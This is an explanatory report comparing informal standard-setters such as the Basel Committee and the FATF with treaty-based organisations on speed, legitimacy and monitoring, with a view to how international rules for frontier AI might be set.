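# Informal standard-setting bodies and treaty-based organisations: speed, legitimacy and monitoring, and the choice for frontier AI

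## The two kinds of body and how to compare them

An international standard-setting body is a group of governments or regulators that agrees on common rules, which its members then apply at home. Governments can create one by treaty, as they did with the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets safety rules for air travel. They can also do without a treaty and have officials meet under a charter that is not legally binding. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes rules for banks, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which writes rules against money laundering, both work this way, and most countries now follow at least part of what they publish.

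People who want international rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) face the same choice, and they have looked for precedents of both kinds. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists ICAO, arms control treaties and the financial standard-setters among the models scholars have drawn on.

*Informality in Global Governance* (Abbott and Biersteker) describes treaty-based organisations such as the UN and the International Monetary Fund as a dominant form of cooperation between states in the twentieth century, with a turn towards informal bodies from the 1980s. The counts in *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) show the same turn, with the number of treaty-based organisations levelling off in the 1990s while informal ones kept multiplying. *The New Terrain of Global Governance* (Roger and Rowan, 2023) puts informal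 bodies at one third of all international organisations now operating.

### Terms

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. This standard definition comes from Article 2 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). It applies whatever the document is called, so a "pact" or a "protocol" is a treaty if it meets the definition.

Ratification is the step by which a state that has signed a treaty becomes legally bound by it. Many countries need a vote at home first. The United States, for instance, can ratify only after two thirds of the senators present have consented. The gap between signature and ratification is meant to give states time to win domestic approval and pass the laws the treaty will need, according to the UN's treaty glossary on InforMEA.

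A treaty-based organisation is an international body that states have founded by treaty. One example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which a state joins by ratifying its founding treaty. An informal body is a standing group of governments or regulators with no founding treaty and no power to make law. The Basel Committee is one, and under its charter (2018) its decisions "do not have legal force."

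Scholars define informal bodies differently. Vabulas and Snidal count only groups with neither a treaty nor a permanent secretariat, such as the G20. Their definition would exclude the FATF, which has a secretariat in Paris, and the Basel Committee, whose staff work at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Roger and Rowan classify a body as informal whenever its founding document is not legally binding. This wider definition is better for comparing legal forms, since a body can employ staff without having authority over anyone.

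Soft law means written international commitments that states or regulators expect one another to follow but that do not bind them legally. The FATF's Recommendations are an example. A standard here is a written minimum requirement that members agree to put into their own law or supervision. Besides standards, the Basel Committee issues two weaker kinds of text. Guidelines add detail to a standard, and sound practices describe what good supervisors already do. The Committee expects members to implement its standards in full and by a deadline, but lets them be stricter. Each country turns the standards into national rules through its own procedures, which is called domestic implementation.

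Private organisations write standards too. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has national standards institutes as members, some of them private, and companies mostly decide for themselves whether to comply with its standards. In accounting, the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Financial Services* (2025) describes the IFRS Foundation as an independent, privately funded organisation that develops international standards. After many years of talks about convergence, the American authorities kept their own accounting rules, which they had never promised to give up. A bank supervisor on the Basel Committee, by contrast, has taken part in the committee's decision and committed itself to carrying it out.

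Industry self-regulation is a further step away from government. Firms write their own rules, as an AI company does when it publishes its own safety policy. Such rules can be strict, but no public authority has agreed to them, and the firm can usually change them when it wants.

### How the Basel Committee and the FATF began

The BIS's *History* traces the Basel Committee to two bank failures in 1974, which exposed how poorly anyone was supervising banks' business abroad. Bankhaus Herstatt, a private bank in Cologne, lost heavily on currency trading, and the German authorities closed it in June. Other banks had already paid it Deutsche marks that day but did not receive the dollars they had bought. The second failure was that of Franklin National Bank in the United States.

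The central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a club of rich industrial countries, set up the Basel Committee at the end of 1974. According to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*, it first met in February 1975 and within the year had issued a paper, later nicknamed the Concordat, on how home and host countries should share the supervision of a bank's foreign branches. No parliament had to ratify the committee's creation or the paper. The committee has since grown to 45 institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

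The FATF came out of the war on drugs. In July 1989 the leaders of the G7, the seven largest advanced economies, met in Paris and issued a declaration (text hosted by the American Presidency Project). One paragraph used both legal forms. It called on countries to ratify and apply a new UN convention against drug trafficking, and it convened a "financial action task force" to study how criminals launder money through banks and report by April 1990. The task force first met on 18 September (Zagaris, 1989, *G-7 Financial Action Task Force Prepares for Recommendations*).

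Its 16 members were the seven summit countries, the European Commission, and eight other countries with expertise or a particular concern with the problem, including Switzerland and Luxembourg. They agreed on 40 Recommendations within a year, according to the FATF's anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019). The body was meant to be temporary and formally remained so for three decades, until ministers gave it an open-ended mandate in April 2019.

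### What a standard looks like

The Basel Committee's best-known standard is a ratio. Capital is, roughly, the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses before depositors lose anything, and most of it is shareholders' money. The current text, the Basel Committee's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements*, sets this floor:

total capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

Risk weights scale each asset by how likely it is to go bad. A loan with a weight of 100% counts in full, and a safer one with a weight of 50% counts for half. If we ignore other risks, a bank with €1 billion of loans, all weighted at 100%, has €1 billion of risk-weighted assets. It needs at least €80 million of capital and can borrow the other €920 million from depositors and lenders. If the same loans were weighted at 50%, it would need only €40 million of capital.

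Suppose borrowers default on €10 million of the fully weighted loans and the bank recovers none of it. Capital falls to €70 million and risk-weighted assets to €990 million, so the ratio drops to about 7.1% and the bank is in breach. To make this less likely, the committee asks for a buffer of 2.5% on top of the minimum, or €25 million here. A bank that had started with €105 million would still have a ratio of about 9.6% after the loss. It would have used part of its buffer and would face limits on payouts such as dividends, but it would still meet the minimum.

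None of this binds a bank until a national authority writes it into its own rules. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists a total capital ratio of 8 percent among the minimum requirements for national banks. That requirement is law, although the Basel text it derives from is not.

The FATF's standards mostly describe conduct. Recommendation 10, on customer due diligence, is typical. Countries must forbid banks from keeping anonymous accounts and require them to check each customer's identity against reliable, independent documents. If the customer is a company, the bank must find out who ultimately owns or controls it. A passport may be enough for a person opening a savings account, but a company owned by another company abroad will take more work. The FATF (2012) accepts that countries with different legal and financial systems cannot all take identical measures, so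 it lets them adapt how they meet the standards.

The two standards require different kinds of checking. An outsider who trusts the risk weights can check a bank's capital ratio by arithmetic, but someone has to read its files to find out whether it really knows its customers.

### Speed, legitimacy and monitoring

Comparing the two legal forms takes three tests, and each of them has parts that can point in different directions.

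Speed covers the time a body takes to produce a first text, the time it takes to revise it, and the time countries take to put it into national law. Informal bodies have a good but uneven record on first texts. The FATF produced its first text in less than a year. The Basel Committee produced the Concordat as quickly, but its first capital standard came only in July 1988, thirteen years after it began to meet. The FATF has revised its 2012 Recommendations in most years since. It extended them to virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies in October 2018 and added detailed rules in June 2019. The latest change reported by the FATF (2026), made in June, is meant to stop sanctions from blocking humanitarian aid.

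Implementation takes most of the time. The 1988 capital standard gave countries until the end of 1992 to implement it. In 2017 the committee finished its reforms in response to the 2007–09 financial crisis, but American regulators were still only proposing rules to implement the last part in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements*.

Treaties can also be slow. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties was adopted in May 1969 and entered into force more than ten years later, in January 1980, though other treaties have taken much less time. The more general difference is that a treaty needs domestic approval before the commitment, whereas officials in an informal body commit first and the domestic procedure follows. A comparison that measures time only up to publication will therefore favour the informal body, perhaps by years.

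A body is legitimate when others have good reason to accept the rules it makes. One reason is that they had a say in the rules, which political scientists call input legitimacy. Another is that the rules work, which is called output legitimacy.

Input depends on who decides and whom they consult. The Basel Committee decides by consensus among its members, but it must open every draft standard to public comment, normally for 90 days. A supervisor from a country outside the committee can therefore object to a draft but cannot block it. In 2019 the FATF had 38 members, while 205 countries had signed up to its standards, mostly through regional bodies.

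Input can also fail inside a member country. The Congressional Research Service reports complaints from some members of Congress that the committee's capital rules in effect override US law, because regulators settle them abroad before Congress or the American public has examined them. It also notes, as a reason to doubt the complaint, that American rules have departed from the Basel text where Congress had legislated otherwise, such as on the use of credit ratings.

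Output is harder to measure. The BIS itself says that banks entered the 2007–09 crisis with too much leverage and too little liquidity, and that the capital framework then in place needed fundamental strengthening. That counts against the committee, although we cannot tell from the crisis alone how banks would have fared without a common standard.

Monitoring depends on whom the body checks, what access its reviewers get, and what follows from a bad result. For the 8% ratio, reviewers could check whether the national rulebook includes it, ask whether the supervisor enforces it, or go into a bank and measure its capital. Since 2012 the Basel Committee has run a programme that concentrates on the rulebooks, and by 2016 it had reviewed every member's risk-based capital rules and published its assessments. National supervisors remain responsible for checking the banks' own books.

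Monitors' access ranges from reading what a government submits to inspecting sites in person. Peer evaluation, in which experts from other members assess a country by an agreed method, usually falls between the two. Verification is more demanding because it requires checking a claim through independent access to sites, systems or records, as IAEA inspectors do at nuclear plants. The consequences of non-compliance range from an awkward published report to the loss of access to a market.

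A simple and common view of the first two tests is that informal bodies are faster and treaty-based organisations are more legitimate. Both claims have support in the literature. Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, argue that states turn to informal bodies when they want speed and flexibility, and sometimes when they prefer weaker enforcement. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends open multilateral rule-making for AI, on the model of the UN climate convention and the World Trade Organization, because wide participation makes rules fairer and more legitimate. It also acknowledges that consensus is hard to reach and coordination is expensive.

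This claim needs testing. It would be much weaker if a treaty-based organisation could change its rules in months, or if outsiders adopted an informal body's standards because they thought them sound, without fearing punishment by markets. The simple view also leaves out monitoring. The FATF started checking its own members in 1991, a year after it wrote its first Recommendations, without a treaty to authorise it, although one might expect treaties to have the advantage in monitoring.

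## Choosing the legal form: why the Basel Committee and the FATF have no treaty

### What the founding documents commit members to

Both bodies disclaim legal force but ask a good deal of their members. The Basel Committee disclaims any "formal supranational authority" in section 3 of its charter and relies instead on its members' commitments. Members promise to implement the committee's standards on time, undergo reviews of their rules and supervisory practices, and promote global financial stability "and not solely national interests". If a country cannot copy a standard word for word into its own law, the committee expects it to adopt the closest equivalent it can.

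Each member institution sends a senior official, such as its head of banking supervision, who makes these promises on its behalf. The official should have the authority to commit the institution, but does not need the authority to commit a state.

The FATF has a shorter disclaimer, in paragraph 48 of its *Mandate of the Financial Action Task Force* (2019): "This Mandate is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations." But in paragraph 6, member countries commit to "endorse and fully implement" the Recommendations and to undergo mutual evaluations, which the FATF publishes. The 2019 mandate added the word "fully". In the previous mandate, which Oxford International Organizations' *Financial Action Task Force Mandate (2012-2020)* (2015) reprints with a commentary by Sara De Vido, members committed only to "endorse and implement" the Recommendations.

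In April 2019 the FATF's ministers tightened the main duty, made the mandate open-ended and kept the legal disclaimer. They explained that the FATF had evolved from a temporary forum into a sustained political commitment. Pavlidis (2021), in *Financial Action Task Force and the Fight against Money Laundering*, argues that they chose not to mark the change with a treaty because they were satisfied with the existing model and saw no need to overhaul it.

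The disclaimers matter because, as Lipson (1991) points out in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, international law treats virtually all commitments between states as binding, whether they are oral or written, and whether a head of state or a lower-level agency made them. Without a disclaimer, readers could be unsure whether a text full of duties was meant to be law.

*Capturing Commitment in Informal, Soft Law Instruments* (Milano and Zugliani, 2019) concludes that the Basel standards have no legal effect under international law, even after decades of use. In its account, domestic regulators write the standards to induce national legislators to comply, and the standards have worked because countries turned them into national legislation. Pavlidis goes further for the FATF and gives its Recommendations a "quasi-hard-law status", because members comply with them so consistently.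 But regular compliance does not make a rule binding, so a government that adopts the 8% rule three years late has not broken international law, and no other state can take it to court.

De Vido thinks the FATF has nonetheless come to resemble an international organisation, with a plenary, a president and a secretariat. It is unclear who would be responsible if such a body committed an international wrong, and no international court had faced the question when she wrote her commentary. Both bodies also rely on treaty-based organisations for practical support. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, provides the FATF's secretariat and channels its funding, much as the BIS houses the Basel Committee's staff.

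### Six reasons to avoid a treaty

Scholars have offered at least six reasons why governments or regulators might prefer an informal body. They don't all fit both cases.

**The founders cannot make treaties.** This explanation fits the Basel Committee well. *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation* (Verdier, 2013) traces the gap the committee filled to the 1940s. The planners of the post-war economy founded treaty-based institutions for money and trade, but they expected strict limits on the movement of capital across borders and so saw no need for one to regulate private finance. When fixed exchange rates collapsed in the 1970s, banking regulators faced new cross-border problems without an international framework. They had no authority to conclude binding agreements, so they could only form a committee.

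This does not explain the FATF, which heads of government founded, or why the Basel Committee has stayed informal. The leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, endorsed the Committee's post-crisis capital rules in Seoul in November 2010, and they had the authority to start treaty negotiations.

**Informal agreements don't need ratification.** Lipson lists this among their main attractions, along with speed and a lower profile. The benefit is larger for the Basel Committee than for the FATF. Bank regulators can often write capital rules under powers their legislature has already given them. The FATF asks countries to make money laundering a crime and to confiscate the proceeds, which usually still takes an act of parliament.

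**Members can revise the rules easily.** If negotiators don't know what the problem will look like in five years, they may not want to fix their answer in a treaty. The FATF began with drug money, extended its standards to the proceeds of other serious crimes in 1996, and had added terrorist financing by its 2003 revision. The Basel Committee replaced its 1988 accord in 2004 and overhauled the replacement after the financial crisis. Ease of revision is probably the best of the six reasons, although some treaties also allow quick changes. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, updates technical annexes by tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline.

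**States give up less sovereignty.** States guard their control over their own law and policy, most of all in matters of security. Vabulas and Snidal found that 32% of informal bodies deal mainly with security, compared with 4% of treaty-based organisations. In the Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, 35 members follow a common export policy for a detailed list of missile parts without any legal obligation. Banking and money laundering are less sensitive, but there too a government can more readily accept a demanding standard if it can depart from it later without breaking the law.

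**Talks can stay private.** Informal bodies usually need no recorded votes and are not bound by the transparency rules now normal in treaty-based organisations. That may have mattered to supervisors who wanted to discuss weak banks frankly. Privacy explains much less about why the standards themselves are set informally, because the Basel Committee has to publish its drafts for comment and the FATF publishes its evaluations of members, though it holds some plenary sessions in private.

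**The founders can choose the members.** The Basel Committee considers how important a country's banks are to international financial stability when it admits new members. The FATF's plenary decides on its own membership. Vabulas and Snidal found that informal bodies are smaller on average than treaty-based ones. A treaty can also restrict membership, as NATO's does, but informality makes enlargement simple. In 2009, after a call from G20 leaders, the Basel Committee admitted new members without amending or ratifying a treaty.

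For the FATF, a simpler explanation is that its founders did not think they were creating an organisation. They wanted a report within a year, which did not require a treaty. Governments found the task force useful and kept renewing it, first for five years at a time and then for eight. By the time anyone might have asked for a treaty, the FATF had operated without one for thirty years.

### Are states giving up on treaties?

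If these advantages are general, treaties should be getting rarer. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014), in *When Structures Become Shackles*, found that they were. From the 1950s to the 1990s, states deposited between 34 and 37 new multilateral treaties (those open to several countries) with the UN Secretary-General in each decade. In the 2000s they deposited 20. Other records from their article also show a fall, though of very different sizes:

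| What was counted | 1990s | 2000s | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General | 37 | 20 | −46% |
| The same, plus amendments and protocols | 109 | 77 | −29% |
| Multilateral treaties in the UN Treaty Series | 406 | 262 | −35% |
| Bilateral treaties in the UN Treaty Series | 12,566 | 9,484 | −25% |
| Treaties sent to the US Senate | 210 | 136 | −35% |
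| Multilateral treaties recorded by France, without European ones | 206 | 90 | −56% |
| Multilateral treaties recorded by the Netherlands | 619 | 587 | −5% |

The most striking figure, Pauwelyn and colleagues' count of no new multilateral treaties in 2011, 2012 and 2013, is also the least reliable, because they mention elsewhere that the UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013. In any case, states have since concluded the Paris Agreement on climate change (2015), a treaty banning nuclear weapons (2017) and one on the high seas (2023).

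The growth of informal bodies is consistent with this. *The Supply of Informal International Governance* (Manulak and Snidal) reports that the number of informal bodies has risen from 27 to more than 140 since 1990, while the number of treaty-based organisations rose only from 320 to 340. *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger 2016) uses a looser definition and counts even more informal bodies, 31 in 1975 and 179 in 2005. These figures make it fairly clear that states now prefer informal bodies when they create a new institution. We can't infer from them whether the number of new treaties has kept falling, because an existing organisation can produce many treaties or none.

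Part of the decline may reflect how many issues treaties already cover. Pauwelyn and colleagues suggest that most major policy issues now have a treaty, and that much of the later work consists of non-binding decisions by its members. They also found that some governments avoid treaties as a matter of policy. Before negotiating a treaty, German ministries must check whether a non-binding understanding would achieve the same goal. Canada often prefers non-binding instruments for routine or technical matters.

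### Whose interests informality serves

Roger doubts that states pick the form that best suits the problem, as the explanations so far assume. He argues that independent regulators in powerful countries like informal bodies because these let them keep control of their international dealings, and that politicians like them because they can use them to bypass domestic opponents. When states disagree about the form, the more powerful ones tend to get the one they want.

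Roger tested this against the usual explanation with data on organisations created between 1950 and 2005. The nature of the problem mattered to some extent, but domestic constraints and the independence of the officials who led the cooperation in powerful states also had a strong influence. He adds that bodies dealing with the same problem in different regions often have different legal forms, which is hard to explain if the problem determines the form.

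Money laundering is one of his examples. The Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering describes itself in its terms of reference as voluntary, with an authority that "does not derive from an international treaty". Its European counterpart, Moneyval, is part of the Council of Europe, a treaty-based organisation. Both evaluate their members against the same FATF standards.

Verdier reaches a similar conclusion about finance. National regulators want some cooperation but resist international oversight of their own work. Banks welcome common rules that make it easier to operate abroad but resist expensive ones. Great powers prefer loose arrangements in which they can use their influence. In his account, initiatives usually succeed when at least one of these groups strongly supports them and the others go along.

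I̶f Roger and Verdier are right, the spread of informal bodies is weak evidence that they work well.

It may only show that they suit the people who create them. The theory fits the Basel Committee, which independent central banks set up and still run, better than the FATF, which politicians founded.

### The case against informal bodies

Verdier's main criticism is that informal networks succeed at the easier tasks. He identifies five goals that financial regulators have pursued together, of which they have largely achieved two: helping one another with supervision and enforcement, and removing barriers to cross-border business by aligning some of their rules. The Concordat, the Basel Committee's early paper on supervising foreign branches, is one of the successes.

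They have done badly at the other three. They had repeated setbacks in raising standards where domestic resistance was strong, as in offshore financial centres. They also struggled to keep safety rules strict. The 1988 capital accord was a major exception, but it weakened over time. Finally, they failed to agree on how to wind up a bank that operates in several countries, so each state often seizes what assets it can for its own creditors.

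An example with invented numbers shows why these tasks differ. Two countries each choose strict or lax capital rules. If both are strict, each gets a benefit of 3 from a safer financial system. If both are lax, each gets 2. If only one is lax, its banks win business from the other's, so it gets 4 and the strict country gets 1. Whatever the other country does, a country gets one point more by being lax (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). Both therefore choose lax rules and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both were strict.

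This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be strict does not solve it if there is no penalty for breaking the promise, but a penalty of more than one point would. By contrast, once two countries have agreed which of them supervises a foreign branch, neither has much to gain from breaking the agreement, so a non-binding text may be enough.

A government can still be penalised for departing from a standard when no treaty binds it. *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* (2023) accepts that departing from a Basel standard carries no legal penalty, but lists other consequences: the government may lose credibility in later negotiations, investors may lose confidence in its banks, and foreign regulators may impose extra requirements on them. If these together outweigh the gain from being lax, governments may follow the standard even though it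 is informal.

The FATF depends even more on costs of this kind, because some countries profit from accepting dirty money and so have a strong incentive to promise reform and then delay it.

A treaty probably would not have done better on Verdier's hard tasks either. Some economists and lawyers have called for a treaty-based World Financial Authority, but the banks, regulators and great powers that keep the present standards weak would also negotiate the treaty, and they could make it weak too. Verdier thought radical change unlikely and expected, at most, a gradual move towards more binding rules. Ten years later, *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance* (2023) found the informal model still in place.

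A second objection, raised in the US Congress, is that parliaments lose control. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, notes that the Basel Committee's post-crisis standards often enter national legislation without significant parliamentary debate. By then, a legislature that wants changes has to reopen an agreement among many countries. Roger's findings add to this concern, because they suggest that governments sometimes choose the informal route to get round domestic opposition.

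Treaties also raise concerns about accountability. In December 2012 the US Senate rejected a UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, and Pauwelyn and colleagues link the vote to fears that unaccountable international officials would make American law. But the Senate was able to block the convention, and it has no vote on Basel standards.

Informal commitments are also easier to abandon. Lipson discusses SALT II, a 1979 treaty limiting American and Soviet nuclear weapons, which the United States signed but never ratified. In March 1981 the State Department announced that the country would not undercut the agreement if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. President Reagan kept criticising it and did not make clear which parts he would observe. By 1985 he was accusing the Soviets of irreversible violations and reserving the right to respond, and in 1986 he abandoned the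 limits.

States can also leave treaty-based organisations, as Britain and France did when they withdrew from the UN Industrial Development Organization. A formal withdrawal is visible, whereas a government can gradually stop following an informal standard while still attending the meetings. Even so, Vabulas and Snidal found that states generally keep informal bodies for long periods, although they could easily abandon them or turn them into treaty-based organisations.

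### A test for choosing the form

Roger summarises the conditions under which other scholars expect each legal form. The table below compares the Basel Committee and the FATF against those conditions. The last two columns are a rough judgement.

| Condition | Favours a treaty | Favours an informal body | Basel Committee | FATF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the future | Low | High | High | High |
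| Urgency | Routine problem | Crisis | Crisis at the start, then mostly routine | Fairly urgent at the start |
| Sensitivity of the information | Low | High | High for individual banks, low for standards | Mixed |
| Temptation to cheat | High | Low | Low for sharing supervision, high for capital rules | High |
| Number of countries | Large | Small | Small | 16 at the start, now most of the world |

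The FATF fits the informal column poorly because countries have a strong temptation to cheat on its standards, which now apply to far more countries than it has members. Its survival suggests that something other than a treaty can press countries to comply, though the same pressure may not exist in other fields.

Founders could therefore ask four questions, roughly in this order:

1. Would a member gain by breaking the rules, and could anyone make it pay without a treaty? If it would gain and nobody could, the case for a treaty with real powers of enforcement is strong. If members mainly need to coordinate, an informal body will probably do.

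2. Does checking compliance require access that a government or company might refuse? Officials can agree to show one another their files, but a lasting right for outsiders to enter a site needs a firmer legal basis.

3. Would the countries that matter most ratify? If not, a treaty among the rest may achieve little. An informal body is then a fallback, and its founders should not assume that it will solve the problem the treaty was for.

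4. How soon will the rules need rewriting? If the answer is a year or two, the detailed rules should not depend on a fresh ratification each time.

The answers may conflict, for instance when cheating is tempting and the technology is changing quickly. Founders can then put the lasting obligations in a treaty and the details in texts that are easier to change. The World Health Organization's 2003 tobacco convention works this way. It is binding, and its members have adopted at least seven sets of non-binding guidelines on how to carry it out.

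## Writing and revising standards without a treaty

Even without ratification, the members of an informal body have to draft a new standard, agree on it and turn it into national law. The Basel Committee and the FATF draft and agree on standards at very different speeds, and both depend on national governments to enact them.

### From working group to Basel standard

The Basel Committee's members do most of the drafting themselves. Under its charter, permanent groups of senior staff each look after a major area of work, and working groups of experts help them with technical questions. The committee can also create a task force to do one job within a limited time. Even the secretariat consists mainly of officials on loan from member institutions.

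A new standard normally goes through five steps:

1. A working group or task force prepares a draft, and the committee agrees to publish it.

2. Anyone may comment in writing. They normally have 90 days, or 45 for a technical amendment to an existing standard. The committee publishes the comments unless their authors ask for confidentiality.

3. The drafters revise the text and the committee adopts it by consensus. It meets about three times a year, but its chair can call extra meetings, including by video.

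4. If the decision is a major one, the committee seeks the endorsement of its oversight body, the Group of Central Bank Governors and Heads of Supervision (the governors, for short).

5. The committee publishes the final text with a deadline for domestic implementation.

A 90-day consultation fits between two ordinary meetings, which are about four months apart. The committee could therefore publish a draft after one meeting and adopt the final text at the next, but it usually takes much longer.

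The Basel Committee's recent work on the world's most systemically important banks, which must hold extra capital, is a fair example of its pace. In March 2026 the governors endorsed a review of how the committee identifies these banks. In May the committee agreed to consult on the question, and it published its draft on 16 October, seven months after the governors' decision (Basel Committee, 2026). On the same day it finished a related reform against "window dressing", in which banks shrink temporarily around reporting dates to look less important than they are. It had first consulted on that reform in March 2024, more than two and a half years earlier.

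One reason for the delay is that the committee decides by consensus. The charter does not define consensus, but in practice the committee does not outvote a member that seriously objects. The worst recent dispute was over the "output floor", part of the package that completed Basel III in 2017. Large banks may use their own models to estimate risk, and these tend to give lower capital requirements than the committee's standard method. The floor limits how much lower they can be. American officials favoured a high floor, while France and Germany, whose banks relied heavily on models, wanted a low one or none. The governors called off a meeting planned for January 2017 and did not agree until December, when they set the floor at 72.5% of the standard method's result.

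To see why they argued for so long over one number, take a bank that has €1 billion of risk-weighted assets by the standard method but only €600 million by its own models. With the floor at 72.5%, it must count €725 million. Its 8% minimum capital requirement rises from €48 million to €58 million, and each further percentage point on the floor would add €0.8 million. Banks could work out these sums and take them to their governments.

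The same governors can act quickly when nobody loses from the decision. In March 2020, within weeks of the pandemic reaching Europe and America, they postponed the deadline for the whole 2017 package by a year.

### How the FATF changes a Recommendation

All FATF members meet in a plenary every February, June and October. Between meetings, a policy working group drafts changes to the Recommendations, which the plenary adopts by consensus. Ministers set the FATF's mandate and priorities but do not have to endorse each new text. The FATF often publishes drafts for comment but has no fixed comment period, unlike the Basel Committee, which allows 90 days.

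The revision of Recommendation 16 shows the whole process. The recommendation requires banks to send information about the payer and the payee with a transfer, so that investigators can trace the money. In October 2020 the G20 adopted a plan to make cross-border payments cheaper and faster, which included a review of this rule. The FATF published a draft revision in February 2024 and, after many objections from the payments industry, a second one a year later. The plenary adopted the final text in June 2025. Among other things, it requires a cross-border payment of more than 1,000 dollars or euros between individuals to carry the sender's name, address and date of birth. Countries have until the end of 2030 to apply it.

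Simpler changes go faster. In October 2024 the FATF published a draft intended to stop banks from turning away poor customers out of excessive caution. The draft called for countries to encourage lighter checks where the risk is low. The plenary adopted it the following February.

The layout of the FATF's standards also helps. Each Recommendation is short, and a longer interpretive note gives the detailed requirements. The FATF can therefore agree on a principle first and work out the details later. When it extended its standards to virtual assets in October 2018, it added a few lines to Recommendation 15 and two definitions to the glossary, which established that exchanges and similar businesses had to follow anti-money-laundering rules. The interpretive note came in June 2019. It required countries to license or register these businesses and extended the "travel rule", which covers information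 about the payer and payee, to crypto transfers. The FATF then changed its evaluation method so that reviewers could check the new duties.

The FATF has acted fastest in an emergency. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it held an extraordinary plenary in Washington on 29 and 30 October. It added terrorist financing to its work and adopted eight special recommendations, including duties to freeze terrorists' assets and report suspicious transactions. Members were to comply by June 2002.

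But the UN, a treaty-based organisation, had acted even faster. On 28 September its Security Council adopted Resolution 1373, which legally obliged every member to make the financing of terrorism a crime and freeze terrorists' funds. One of the FATF's eight recommendations was to carry out that resolution.

### How long each step takes

The table lists the main cases. "Trigger" is the event that started the work or made it urgent. If there was no such event, the count starts from the first published draft.

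| Standard | Trigger | Text agreed | Time to agree | Domestic implementation | Time after the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel I | Latin American debt crisis, August 1982 | July 1988 | 5 years 11 months | Deadline: end of 1992 | 4 years 5 months |
| Basel II | First draft, June 1999 | June 2004 | 5 years | Deadline: end of 2006, or 2007 for advanced methods. First large US banks: April 2014 | 2½ to 3½ years. US: 9 years 10 months |
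| Basel III | Failure of Lehman Brothers, September 2008 | December 2010 | 2 years 3 months | In stages, January 2013 to January 2019 | 2 to 8 years |
| Completion of Basel III | The same crisis | December 2017 | 9 years 3 months | Deadline: January 2023. US rules not final in December 2026 | 5 years 1 month. US: 9 years so far |
| FATF, terrorist financing | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | October 2001 | 7 weeks | Deadline for members: June 2002 | 8 months |
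| FATF, virtual assets (principle) | G20 request, March 2018 | October 2018 | 7 months | See next row | |
| FATF, virtual assets (details) | Principle agreed, October 2018 | June 2019 | 8 months | Travel rule in law in 85 of 117 countries surveyed by mid-2025 | 6 years |
| FATF, lighter checks for low risks | First draft, October 2024 | February 2025 | 4 months | No comparable count yet | |
| FATF, payment information | G20 plan, October 2020 | June 2025 | 4 years 8 months | Deadline: end of 2030 | 5½ years |
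| FATF, humanitarian aid | No single event | June 2026 | | Too early to tell | |

The FATF can write and revise standards quickly. Its first rules on terrorist financing took seven weeks, and several revisions took between four and eight months each, although the payment rule took almost five years. The Basel Committee is slow at both, and its quickest entry in the table, Basel III, took over two years even though it was written during the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

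Countries are slow to write either body's standards into national law. Many took years to comply with the terrorist-financing standards, even though these came with a deadline.

Neither the FATF nor the Basel Committee has a treaty, so legal form cannot explain why the FATF drafts so much faster. The type of rule each writes is probably a bigger reason. The FATF mostly tells governments what their laws must achieve and leaves much to them, and it can often extend an existing duty to a new kind of business. The Basel Committee has to choose numbers, and every number makes some banks better off than others. Political pressure matters too, as in 2001, when no government wanted to be the one holding up rules against terrorist money.

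### Where the delay lies

Basel II in the United States is the best-documented case of slow implementation. The country adopted the accord late and with substantial changes, even though its regulators already had the legal powers they needed. *US Implementation of Basel II* recounts how banks and regulators disagreed among themselves for several years and Congress held numerous hearings.

Much of the argument was about a trial run of Basel II, which let the largest banks use their own models to calculate their capital requirements. American regulators ran the trial in 2004 and 2005 and found that the banks' minimum capital would fall by about 15% overall, and by more than a quarter for half of them. Smaller banks, which would stay on the old rules, feared that they could not compete. The regulators eventually required the models only for the very largest banks and kept a separate limit on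 borrowing that ignores risk weights. They issued the final rule in December 2007, after the financial crisis had begun. No bank could use its models to set its requirements until 2014, long after the Basel Committee had published Basel III.

One benefit of this delay was that Congress, which critics say informal standards bypass, plainly had a say. *US Implementation of Basel II* argues that a vigorous domestic process makes regulators more accountable to their own legislature and to the domestic groups affected. But it disadvantages banks, firms and consumers in other countries, who have an interest in the common standard but no voice in Washington. It also takes longer and makes the standard less uniform.

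The final part of Basel III has followed a similar course. The Basel Committee (2025) found that at the end of September 2025, almost three years after the deadline, the picture varied a good deal between parts of the package:

| Part of the final Basel III package | Share of the 27 member jurisdictions applying it |
|---|---|
| Credit risk, operational risk and the output floor | Around 80% |
| Risk that the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy | Nearly 70% |
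| Market risk (losses on traded assets) | Nearly 40% |

The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reports that, as of March, about 75% of the jurisdictions had implemented the standards or would shortly do so. In more than 40% of the jurisdictions, the standards had come into effect only in the previous twelve months. The 75% figure is less informative than the breakdown because it combines rules in force with rules that have yet to take effect.

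The United States is the most important jurisdiction still missing. In 2023 its regulators proposed rules that went well beyond the Basel text and would have raised capital requirements by an estimated 16% for the bank groups they covered. The plan failed because Congress, the banks and some of the Federal Reserve's governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026). A revised version in 2024 would have raised requirements by 9% for the most systemically important banks.

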